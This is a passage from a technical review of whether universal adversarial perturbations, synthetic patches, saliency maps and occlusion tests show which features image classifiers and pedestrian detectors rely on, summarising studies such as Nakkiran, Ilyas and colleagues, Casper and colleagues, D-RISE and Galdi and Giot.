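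White canvases contain no object, but the search still produced visible shapes on them. These shapes differed somewhat from those on photographic canvases, but their average predictive power was similar. The average was also similar for randomly chosen photographs and for photographs of other classes that the network mistakes for the target. A pattern's power to produce the label therefore doesn't depend on cutting pieces out of a real example. How recognisable the pattern is depends at least partly on the canvas. The patterns looked much alike across canvases on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet.

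Even among positive canvases, the choice of canvas affects the score a good deal. Five photographs of frogs gave scores from 0.135 to 0.383, and five of the ImageNet class "hook" gave scores from 0.511 to 1.271. For classes that appear in both sets of results, the paper's class-by-class scores match the best of the five canvases. The score for frogs is therefore 0.383, while the average over the five is 0.28.

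For the smoothing result in the table, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on abrupt changes in the mask, which should favour clean, connected shapes. A strong penalty cut the predictive power by half or more, which they attribute to the loss of predictive background noise. If they are right, much of the effect comes from scattered pixels that a reader would overlook, even in patterns chosen to show what the network has learned.

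### Adversarial examples with no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an image-specific perturbation can control the label a network assigns without containing anything useful for classification. He suspects that the usual method of finding perturbations also adds real features. For instance, altering a picture of a dog so that a network labels it an aeroplane may tint the picture blue, because aeroplanes often appear against the sky.

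To keep such features out, he trains ten more networks on the same data from different random starting points and adds them to the objective:

loss = L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

The first term makes the attacked network f predict the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks, written fᵢ, on the correct label. A real aeroplane feature should affect all eleven networks, so the second term penalises such features and leaves mostly patterns peculiar to f.

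On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changing by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the usual attack fooled the network it was designed against 99.6 per cent of the time and a freshly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's version fooled its own network 98.6 per cent of the time but a fresh one only 0.8 per cent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) had reported that a new network trained only on perturbed images, labelled with the target classes, learns to classify ordinary photographs to some degree. When Nakkiran repeated this test, the new network reached 23.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary images with the usual attack, but only 2.5 per cent with his own perturbations. That is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because the network had learned the deliberately wrong labels.

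Nakkiran's second example has no fragile features to exploit. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve it perfectly even if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the mislabelled examples.

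Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results in a reply published alongside them. They wrote that they had claimed only that useful but fragile features exist and cause some adversarial examples, not all of them. They also saw the experiment as further evidence of a link between transfer and useful content, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones that models failed to learn from.

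Universal perturbations give mixed results by that criterion. AlexNet's sea-lion pattern almost never made other networks predict sea lion, while VGG19's often made VGG16 do so. The AlexNet pattern looks more like one of Nakkiran's bugs, though it still caused many other errors. Nakkiran concludes that "standard PGD [the usual search method] finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". He had to add ten networks to the objective to keep the features out, and researchers compute most targeted universal perturbations without any such precaution. His result therefore shows that a pattern could lack useful content, but it doesn't make that the likely explanation when the pattern is recognisable.

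### Features that help only one kind of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues argue that correlation with the label is too weak a standard for calling a feature "useful", because a meaningless backdoor mark can also predict a label. They would count a feature as truly useful only if networks can learn from it under several kinds of training.

Li's team built versions of CIFAR-10 that retain only the robust features or only the non-robust ones, following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. The procedure alters an image until its internal representation in a chosen network matches that of a training photograph. Using an adversarially trained network produces the robust version, and using an ordinary network produces the non-robust version, which looks like noise to people. The team then trained networks on each version with supervised learning,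 which uses labels, and with three methods that don't. Contrastive learning matches differently altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion removes added noise.

Li and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from normal photographs. In the worst of the four cases, this ratio was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version. Similarly, perturbed images transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between kinds of training, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

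This is a good reason not to treat non-robust features as facts about birds or frogs, but we can learn less from it about what a given classifier relies on. A network trained with labels can depend on a shortcut that no other kind of training would pick up, and Li's own results confirm that the non-robust version still works for supervised learning. Such shortcuts matter to anyone asking how a particular supervised network recognises pedestrians. The argument also concerns patterns that look like noise, but many universal perturbations don't, which is why there is a dispute about them.

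### Features that share the same dimensions

Since 2025 several researchers have traced adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents 100 features, their directions must overlap, and activating one slightly raises or lowers the readings of others. This arrangement, called superposition, works well when few features are active at once, because the interference stays small.

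Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how an attacker could exploit it. Let εᵢ be the overlap between feature i and the target feature, and δᵢ the small amount by which the attacker raises feature i. The target reading then changes by

δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

If 50 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 1.0 to the target reading, even though none of them is the target. On this account, many small disturbances unrelated to birds could make the network detect a bird.

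They tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when the features are rarer. As they made the features rarer, vulnerability rose, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced this packing, called superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could not control superposition directly, so they inferred it from how well another network, a sparse autoencoder, reconstructed the activations. The inferred superposition was lower in adversarially trained models. They present these results as evidence that superposition is one cause of vulnerability, possibly among several.

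*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicts the most effective perturbation in simple linear networks from the overlaps between classes. Actual attacks pointed in nearly the same direction as predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

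They then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score, as expected from the overlaps. The predicted and actual effects on classes other than the source and target correlated at 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, but only at 0.16 when it had 10. Ship-like content in a car pattern could therefore be a side effect of how the classifier stores information.

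However, the effect was strongest in a severely constrained network. With 2 dimensions, the transformer classified only 58.7 per cent of images correctly, against 89.3 per cent with 10. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, produced the effect without an artificial bottleneck. It reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Even so, Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and say it may be secondary in networks with spare capacity. The overlaps were also similar across separately trained networks and seemed to follow visual resemblance, with "cat" relatively close to "dog", so the interfering features may often be related to the target after all.

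Those who take the patterns to be real features can reasonably reply that interference happens between features the network uses. Gorton and Lewis themselves describe attacks as combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts using the same kind of small network. He labelled 30 of 100 features robust and 70 non-robust before training. Adversarial training discarded exactly those 70 at each of the four sparsity levels he tested, including two at which ordinary training kept every feature. He concludes that superposition falls because the network gives up its non-robust features. The design makes this outcome fairly likely, since he defined the robust features as 30 times larger than the others. The network also reconstructs numbers instead of classifying images.

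Superposition also explains recognisable patterns less well than noisy ones. Gorton and Lewis cite the noise-like look of most adversarial perturbations as evidence for superposition, arguing that attacks activate many unrelated features. A universal pattern with a clear bird's head in it needs a further explanation. Perhaps averaging over many images favours the bird feature over the scattered interference.

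### Convincing pictures of the wrong thing

Research on other ways of visualizing networks gives a more general reason for caution. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a prediction, but Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that many of these methods fail simple sanity checks. Zhao's team cut out the regions that Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, marked as important, pasted them onto other images, and found that they did little to produce the class label.

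Feature visualisation is closer to a universal perturbation, because it also optimises an input. It usually starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the resulting image is unrelated to what the unit detects in photographs. They added a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic visualisations with 99.49 per cent accuracy. The circuit passes on the response of a feather detector for photographs and that of a doughnut detector for synthetic images. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows a doughnut. Applying this method to the whole last layer of Inception-V1 lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

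Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such a circuit, but Geirhos and colleagues report a milder form of the same separation in them. If a visualisation of "cat" explained how a network handles cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They found that the networks process visualisations and photographs largely along different paths. They also prove that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only when one already knows a lot about the network, though they still consider it a useful tool.

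The parallel with universal perturbations is imperfect, because a visualisation is wholly synthetic, whereas a universal perturbation is added to a photograph. Defenders of the patterns can argue that a network may process the perturbed photograph much as it processes the original. Gorton and Lewis's measurements give some reason to doubt this. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean photographs activated about 126 of the features found by the sparse autoencoder, while photographs under a strong image-specific attack activated about 351. Universal perturbations may have a different effect. The check that Geirhos and colleagues devised would apply to them directly, by comparing the units that respond to photographs perturbed towards "bird" with the units that respond to real birds, layer by layer.

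## The view that the patterns are hypotheses to be tested on real images

A third view treats a pattern as a source of hypotheses to test on real images. If a pattern for "fly" is full of coloured circles, then coloured circles may affect how the network labels flies, and researchers can test this by showing the network images of real coloured circles. Casper and colleagues developed this approach in 2021 using visible patches, because they doubted that faint perturbations were much use even for generating hypotheses. So none of their experiments starts from the kind of faint universal perturbation that Zhang and Akhtar studied.

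### From a patch to a guess

The patches come from BigGAN, a network that draws realistic pictures from its internal activations. Casper and colleagues leave the pixels alone, change those activations by an amount δ, and let the generator draw the patch. They look for the δ that minimises

E[ L(C(A(x, δ, τ, l)), y) + R ]

Here x is a photograph, l is a place in it, and τ is a distortion such as a blur or a rotation. A is the photograph with the distorted patch pasted at l, C is the attacked classifier, y is the target class and L is the cross-entropy loss. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. E averages over photographs, as for a targeted universal perturbation, and also over distortions and places.

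The generator restricts the search to images that contain objects and surfaces. Optimising pixels directly to get bees classified as flies produced a patch with fine, high-frequency patterns and no coherent objects. The generator's patch for the same task had coloured circles.

Casper and colleagues also shrank real photographs of the target class to the size of a patch, a sixteenth of the image, and pasted them in. The network's average confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, so a successful patch can't be read as just a small picture of that class.

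To form a hypothesis, a person looks through several patches for anything that resembles a real object. The coloured circles suggested a traffic light. The team pasted a photograph of one into a picture that the network had labelled "bee" with 55 per cent confidence, and the network then labelled the picture "fly" with 97 per cent confidence. Similarly, blue objects made the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones. The team used natural objects because a synthetic patch might work through "hidden motifs", details that a viewer overlooks, and an ordinary photograph of a traffic light is less likely to contain them.

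The hypothesis a patch suggests depends on the starting class. Patches that turn traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turn bees into flies. Feature visualisations of "fly", which involve no starting photograph, showed little sign of traffic lights, and those of the African elephant were no bluer than those of the Indian elephant. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, since it finds features that matter only in combination with a bee or an Indian elephant. But it also limits what the patches can suggest. The hypothesis that coloured circles make the network classify a bee as a fly is little evidence of how it recognises a fly by itself.

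### How often the guesses hold

The published examples were selected for success. For each of four pairs of classes, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) shows the 6 images out of 50 in which pasting raised confidence in the target class the most. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for three of the pairs and more for the fourth, traffic lights into flies, but do not report how many failed. They count the fourth pair as a failure because the pasted objects did not produce the label "fly". Three of the four hypotheses therefore led to at least one working example, but this is not a success rate.

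The 2022 paper automates the search and measures how often it succeeds. For each pair of classes, the program makes ten synthetic patches and compares them with 265,457 natural images by the activity they produce in the network's second-to-last layer. It selects the 300 most similar images, excluding any for which the network ranks the target class among its ten most likely. It then tests each of the 300 as a patch on 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the best ten. The success rate is the share of photographs the network labels as the target class with the patch, minus the share it labels that way without it.

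The program found natural patches that worked for all nine pasting attacks on ImageNet networks that the team knew of. The team then ran two larger searches, one between classes the network already tends to confuse and one from clothing to traffic objects. They chose clothing because it usually appears on people, and they wanted to study how a vehicle's vision system might miss a pedestrian.

| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic objects |
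|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked on at least half the photographs | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

These are the best ten of 300 candidates, so most natural look-alikes did worse. As a control, the team cut patches from the middle of real target-class photographs and screened them just as strictly. Of these control patches, 10.4 per cent worked on at least half the photographs of a similar class.

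In some of the successful attacks, cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and black-and-white birds produced the label "killer whale". Between clothing and traffic objects, however, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half the photographs, while almost no natural patch did. Casper and colleagues suggest that the cause may be either their search or pasting attacks in general. The synthetic patches may also have worked through details that no natural object in the collection shares. Whatever the cause, a recognisable object in a synthetic patch is a poor guide to how real objects will affect the network when the two classes are very different.

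Even when pasting a feature into an image changes the label, this shows only that the model responds to the feature. Testing whether the model relies on it would require removing the matching feature from photographs of flies, perhaps by greying out their eyes, and checking whether the label changes. The copy-and-paste experiments do not include this step.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, checked such guesses against known answers by planting twelve associations in a ResNet50. In one, they relabelled training photographs that happened to contain forks as "cicada". Forks then produced that label on 30.8 per cent of test images, while a pasted smiley face produced "bullfrog" on 95.8 per cent. Among seven earlier methods for synthesising features, the generator's patches helped people identify the triggers most on average.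 Sixteen saliency methods had the easier task of finding the trigger in images that already contained it, but most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary features are probably harder to identify. A correct hypothesis can also mislead. A "cicada" patch containing fork tines would reveal a real association between forks and the "cicada" label, but the network presumably still recognises cicadas in pictures without forks.

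### Masking a detector's input

With a classifier, a researcher can hide part of a picture and see which scores fall. A detector's boxes may move, merge or vanish instead, and it isn't obvious which box to compare with the original. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this in 2021 with a method called D-RISE. It works on any detector, because it needs only the inputs and outputs:

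1. Choose one detection to explain, such as a particular pedestrian.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of the picture, each with a different random half of it blacked out in coarse blocks.
3. Run the detector on every copy and compare each candidate box j with the original detection t, using the score s = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ.
4. Keep the highest score for each copy, which measures how well the detection survived.
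5. Add up all the masks, each weighted by its score. Regions that were usually visible when the detection survived come out bright.

IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities. O is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and it is left out for detectors that do not compute it. The factors are multiplied, so one low factor makes the whole score low. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object confidence of 0.5 scores 0.36.

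Petsiuk and colleagues first replaced the detector's learned parameters with random ones, and the D-RISE maps became unintelligible, as they should. For the detector YOLOv3, the brightest point on the D-RISE map lay inside the object's outline for 84.6 per cent of detections, compared with 42.1 per cent for Grad-CAM and 52.0 per cent for plain gradients. They also deleted pixels in order of brightness on the map, starting with the brightest, and measured how much of the detection survived. D-RISE scored 0.0440, barely better than the 0.0464 for plain gradients (lower is better). When they added pixels to an empty image in the same order, D-RISE scored 0.562, compared with 0.456 for plain gradients (higher is better).

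Their test with a planted feature is more convincing. They put a blue dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in the training images and trained YOLOv3 on those images. A dot placed elsewhere could then make the detector report a hydrant that wasn't there, and the map for that false detection highlighted the dot.

On ordinary pictures, the maps showed that detectors use things outside an object's bounding box, such as the tap above a sink. For "person", the average map was brightest over the upper body. The method also works for a box that the detector failed to report. In one example, the detector missed a backpack but the map still highlighted the straps, which suggests that the failure came after the detector had registered them.

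D-RISE is slow, taking 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on the graphics card Petsiuk and colleagues used. Its score is a product of several factors, so the map also can't show whether hiding the feet moved the box or made the object look less like a person. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) separates these two kinds of failure by using gradients to explain the class and each of the four box coordinates separately. But gradients measure sensitivity to very small changes, not large ones such as removing a leg.

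By masking parts of the image, D-RISE can show which part of a real pedestrian a detection depends on, and how much, which a universal pattern can't. But a D-RISE map marks only an area, whereas a pattern displays a particular shape or texture. If the map highlights the torso, the detector might be responding to its outline, the colour of a coat or the texture of cloth. Masking is also limited to what the photographs contain. Casper and colleagues make this objection to every method that needs a dataset, since a synthetic pattern can suggest a feature that nobody thought to include in one.

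### Hiding parts of a pedestrian

Random masks do not follow the body, so Galdi and Giot, in *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization* (2026), hid chosen parts of it. They divided each pedestrian's box by the proportions of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man and filled one region at a time with its average colour. They used drone pictures of university campuses and a Cascade Mask R-CNN detector trained on a general collection of images of people.

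| Region hidden | Share of body height | Average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.51 | 57.38 | 90.28 |
| Head | 1/8 | 81.98 | 55.09 | 87.45 |
| Legs below the knee | 1/4 | 79.83 | 54.53 | 86.26 |
| Lower half | 1/2 | 68.37 | 49.74 | 80.52 |
| Upper half | 1/2 | 35.25 | 30.22 | 59.96 |

Recall is the percentage of pedestrians found, and precision is the percentage of reported pedestrians that are real. Average precision combines the two over a range of confidence levels. It normally can't exceed the highest recall, but here it does, so Galdi and Giot seem to have calculated it in an unusual way. Recall is easier to interpret and ranks the regions in the same order.

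Galdi and Giot also made heat maps with Ablation-CAM, which switches off the network's internal feature maps and records how far the detection score falls. Averaged over many pedestrians, the heat maps concentrated on the legs. Yet hiding the legs lowered recall by only 2.9 points, compared with 27.2 points for the upper half. The heat maps would therefore have misled anyone using them to predict which half mattered more, which is the problem that critics of visualisations describe. The occlusion result also agrees with the average "person" map from D-RISE, although the detectors and photographs were different.

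The regions differ in size, so the comparison is rough. The head is half as tall as the leg region, and hiding it reduced recall nearly as much. Part of the loss from hiding the upper half may also occur because the detector draws a box around the visible legs alone, and that box overlaps too little with the full body to count as correct. This would lower both recall and precision. The same could happen when the lower half is hidden, but a detector may infer a whole person more easily from a head and torso than from legs.

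When the lower body was hidden, the heat maps shifted to the upper body. Galdi and Giot take this as a sign that the detector can use one part of the body when another is missing. A universal pattern would not reveal this ability. But their method can test only the regions they chose in advance, so it would miss a detector's dependence on the shadow beside a pedestrian.

### Shape without texture

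Hiding a leg removes its outline, colour and texture together. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, isolate shape by optimising a plain silhouette on a black background. They describe its outline as a sum of rotating terms:

F(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), with k from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π

The real and imaginary parts of F(t) give the horizontal and vertical position of a point that travels once around the outline. The terms with k = 1 and −1 produce an ellipse, and higher terms add finer detail. The program fills in the outline, passes the picture to a classifier and adjusts the coefficients cₖ to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class.

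For most of the seven classifiers, this produced the intended label for more than 96 per cent of ImageNet's 1,000 classes once K exceeded 20, and the lowest figure was about 90 per cent. Confidence in a silhouette for "ice bear" rose from 1 per cent at K = 5 to 99 per cent at K = 25. Shape alone can therefore produce almost any label, but as with universal patterns, the optimiser could use any shape that produced the label. The silhouette for "tench" looks like a fish, but the one for "golden retriever" is harder for a person to recognise, even though the network gave it 81.5 per cent confidence. A test of whether classifiers rely on shape would keep the texture of a real photograph and disturb only the animal's outline.

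Wang and colleagues also used their shapes to mask photographs. A classifier still recognised a racket from 3.95 per cent of the picture, and it labelled a boxer dog as a basenji when the mask hid the dog's face. This is closer to a removal test, but the team acknowledges that the mask's outline can carry information about a class.

Their detector experiment has the same problem. They covered part of a person with a white shape and optimised the shape's outline until YOLOv3 missed the person. In one example, confidence fell to 15.9 per cent, while rectangles, ellipses, triangles and stars of similar area left it between 93.2 and 94.9 per cent. This shows that when part of a pedestrian is hidden, the form of the cover can matter as much as what lies behind it. The experiment doesn't test whether the detector uses the pedestrian's own outline, because the optimised outline belongs to the cover.

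### A protocol for one hypothesis

Suppose a team suspects that its pedestrian detector depends on legs. These methods could be combined as follows:

1. The team collects several universal patterns that make the detector report pedestrians in empty scenes, computed from different photographs and starting points. People who don't know the target class describe what they see. If most of them mention legs or paired upright strips, the hypothesis is worth testing.
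2. Before any test, the team writes down a prediction. For example, on upright, fully visible pedestrians, hiding the bottom quarter of the body will lower recall by at least ten points, and by more than hiding any other quarter. The figure of ten is a judgement, but it has to come first.
3. For the removal test, the team covers each quarter of the body in turn with a rectangle of the same size, and then a patch of background beside the person. It repeats this with an average colour, a blur and a reconstructed background, since every cover adds edges of its own. It also checks for boxes that have merely shrunk to fit the visible part of the body.
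4. For the insertion test, the team pastes legs cut from photographs into road scenes without people, at a realistic size and position. Torsos, fence posts and scrambled pieces of leg serve as controls. The team subtracts the rate at which the detector reports pedestrians in the same scenes with nothing pasted in.

| Hiding legs meets the prediction | Pasted legs produce more detections than the controls | Interpretation |
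|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The detector relies on legs, and they can be enough by themselves |
| Yes | No | The detector relies on legs together with the rest of the body |
| No | Yes | The detector responds to legs without depending on them |
| No | No | People misread the pattern, or it works through other details |

The removal test determines whether the detector relies on the legs. If hiding them reduces detection accuracy no more than hiding a different quarter of the body, whichever cover the team uses, the prediction is wrong even if the patterns look like legs. The team should still repeat the test with the torso covered, because a detector that can use either part may lose little accuracy when only one is hidden. Photographs of pedestrians standing behind parked cars would provide a further check without artificial cover.

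This prediction would fail for Galdi and Giot's detector, since hiding the legs lowered its recall by 2.9 points, not ten. Their study did not hide the torso on its own or two regions at once, and it used aerial images, where legs may look different than in images from a car's camera.

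## Whether recognisable patterns carry the information that classifies real images

A classifier with two inputs shows how a perturbation can work mainly through something that classifies no real image. Its score is

s = x₁ + 3·x₂

and it answers "bird" when s is positive and "not a bird" when s is negative. In real images, x₁ is 2 for a bird and −2 for anything else, while x₂ is always 0. The classifier never makes a mistake, and all its correct answers come from x₁.

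Now suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.6. The perturbation that raises the score most is (0.6, 0.6). It adds 0.6 through x₁ and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 through x₂, or 2.4 in total, which moves the score of every non-bird from −2 to 0.4. This is a targeted universal perturbation with a success rate of 100 per cent, and three quarters of its effect comes through x₂. Anyone who used it to infer which inputs the classifier relies on would rank x₂ first. But on real images the classifier relies only on x₁, since fixing x₂ at zero doesn't change its output and fixing x₁ at zero removes all the information it uses to identify birds.

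### Directions in which the training images never vary

Ordinary training would probably not leave a weight of 3 on a useless input. As long as x₂ is zero, the gradient of the training loss with respect to its weight is also zero, so only weight decay changes the weight. If weight decay shrinks it by 0.1 per cent per step, a weight of 3 falls below 0.05 after about 4,100 steps. The example therefore shows that inferring reliance from a pattern can fail in principle, but it is not evidence that the inference fails for trained networks.

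Without weight decay, some trained networks do have this flaw. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer of m units, trained on data that never vary in ℓ of their d dimensions. They proved that, with high probability, the gradient of the output in those unused directions has a norm of at least

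√(kℓ / 2md)

where k is the number of hidden units active for the given input. If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this comes to about 0.35. They also proved that one small perturbation in the unused directions can change the label of many inputs, even though it brings them no closer to the other class. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduced the problem. The second proof needs more than thirty times as many unused directions as hidden units, and real photographs vary at least a little in most directions. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions out of 3,072 account for 95 per cent of the variance, not all of it.

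The weights in an unused direction keep their random starting values, so a pattern built from them should look like noise and is unlikely to contain a clear bird's head. The linear example is therefore a weaker objection to recognisable patterns than to noisy ones. But a pattern could still contain a bird's head that contributes very little, alongside noise that causes most of its effect.

### Which parts of the pattern produce the label

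To test this, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares, 80 pixels on a side, from each universal pattern. They added each square by itself to the test images and recorded how often the network classified the images as the target class. They worked mostly with ImageNet-M10, a set of ten broad classes such as bird, feline and truck, each made of six ImageNet classes. Their ResNet-18 reached 95.7 per cent accuracy on it, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

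The squares with the highest success rates also looked most like the target class. Under a 2-norm budget, some squares contain much larger pixel changes than others. This could have explained the result, so the team first scaled every square up to the norm of the largest. They judged the likeness by eye, without asking independent viewers, so they have no measure of how closely recognisability and success are correlated.

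The unrecognisable parts also matter somewhat. When the budget limits each pixel value separately, the optimiser fills the whole frame, and many squares have little effect by themselves. Park and colleagues found that blanking out these weak squares, or overwriting them with copies of the most successful ones, lowered the success rate of the whole pattern. They suggest that the weak squares help slightly when combined with the rest.

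Later work on textures is consistent with the main finding. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) builds universal patterns from smaller local textures, and its pattern for "shield" contains textures that look like shields. When the textures were too small, they usually stopped being recognisable and stopped strengthening the attack. However, the published examples were chosen because they were recognisable, so they don't show how often recognisable textures occur.

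Universal perturbations also withstand shifting better than image-specific ones. Park and colleagues shifted both kinds across 256 test images, wrapping whatever left one edge round to the other. Image-specific perturbations fell to the 10 per cent chance level once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal ones lost some of their effect but stayed well above chance after many larger shifts.

The pattern's survival under translation mostly confirms that it is universal and that the network tolerates shifts. A picture of a bird would also survive being moved, but Park and colleagues sketch a reason to expect this from any universal pattern. Let T be a shift, δ the pattern and x a photograph. The shifted photograph T(x) is another photograph, so δ should work on it. A network that tolerates shifts will treat T(x) + δ like the same picture moved back, which is x + T⁻¹(δ). So the shifted pattern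 should work on x as well. The argument doesn't depend on the pattern resembling a bird, and it would apply equally to a universal pattern that looked like static.

### Training a new network on mislabelled images

Cutting up a pattern shows where its effect lies, but not whether the effective part has anything to do with real birds. Ilyas and colleagues devised a test for that in 2019. They start from two definitions, in which y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and f is a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over real images:

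- f is useful if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0
- f is robustly useful if E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature. In the linear example, with equal numbers of birds and non-birds, x₁/2 is robust because its correlation with the label is 1 on real images and still 0.7 under the worst allowed change. The input x₂ is useless. Half the total score, s/2, has a correlation of 1 on real images and −0.2 under attack, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature by the definitions, even though its usefulness comes entirely from x₁ and its weakness from x₂.

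Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and credit it to Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. They argue that their retraining test closes it:

1. For each training image, draw a target class at random.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network report the target class, and add it to the image.
3. Replace the correct label with the target. A photograph that plainly shows a dog may now be labelled "bird".
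4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

What a person sees in the training images is unrelated to the labels. If the new network still recognises real birds, the perturbations must have contained something also found in real birds. In the linear example, a new classifier could fit every label using x₂ alone, but it would then do no better than chance on real images.

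The new network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training, and 87.9 per cent on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 96.6. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0 per cent. They got only 11.3 per cent with perturbations built by Nakkiran's method, which keeps other networks from being fooled, so the test can also give a negative result.

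Park and colleagues ran the same test with universal perturbations in step 2. All three of their comparisons have ten classes, so random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy.

| Images and perturbation budget | Accuracy after training on image-specific perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, 2-norm of 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, 8 per pixel value | 78.7% | 26.5% |
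| CIFAR-10, 2-norm of 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

A new network trained using the universal perturbations, in which people can see birds and trucks, classified real images far less accurately than one trained using the perturbations that look like noise. Its accuracy of 23 per cent is well above chance, so the universal patterns contain some information. However, even a ResNet-18 whose features stay at their random starting values does better, at over 30 per cent.

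The comparison was reasonably fair. A universal pattern fails on some images, so Park and colleagues kept only the images where it succeeded and cut the image-specific set to match. They also tried a range of training settings and reported the best result for each kind of perturbation.

A difference that is harder to remove is that the team used one universal pattern for a whole batch of images, because each pattern takes a lot of computation to produce. Many of the images labelled "bird" therefore contain the same faint pattern. A new network could learn to detect that exact pattern, much as it would a backdoor mark, without learning anything that applies to varied real birds. Image-specific perturbations don't offer this shortcut because they differ from picture to picture. If the network relied on it, the 23.2 per cent figure understates how much information about real images the universal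 patterns contain.

Park and colleagues tried larger numbers of distinct patterns, and accuracy barely rose, but distinct patterns for the same class may not differ by much. When they computed several for "feline" from different starting points, the results looked alike, and a penalty that pushed the patterns' internal representations apart mostly rearranged the same shapes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had called such patterns diverse in 2016 because their pixel values hardly correlate, but Park and colleagues doubt that pixel values are the right comparison. They got real variety only by training a network on the 60 original classes and targeting each kind of bird separately, which produced the outline of a chicken in one pattern and the neck of an ostrich in another. They report that making the patterns look more varied also had limited effect on accuracy, which counts against the shortcut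 explanation but doesn't exclude it.

### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues also tested cases between a perturbation for one image and a perturbation for all images. They computed patterns over sets of K images and repeated the retraining test for each K. This time they kept the training settings fixed, which may be why the last figure is below 23.2.

| Images per pattern (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
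|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

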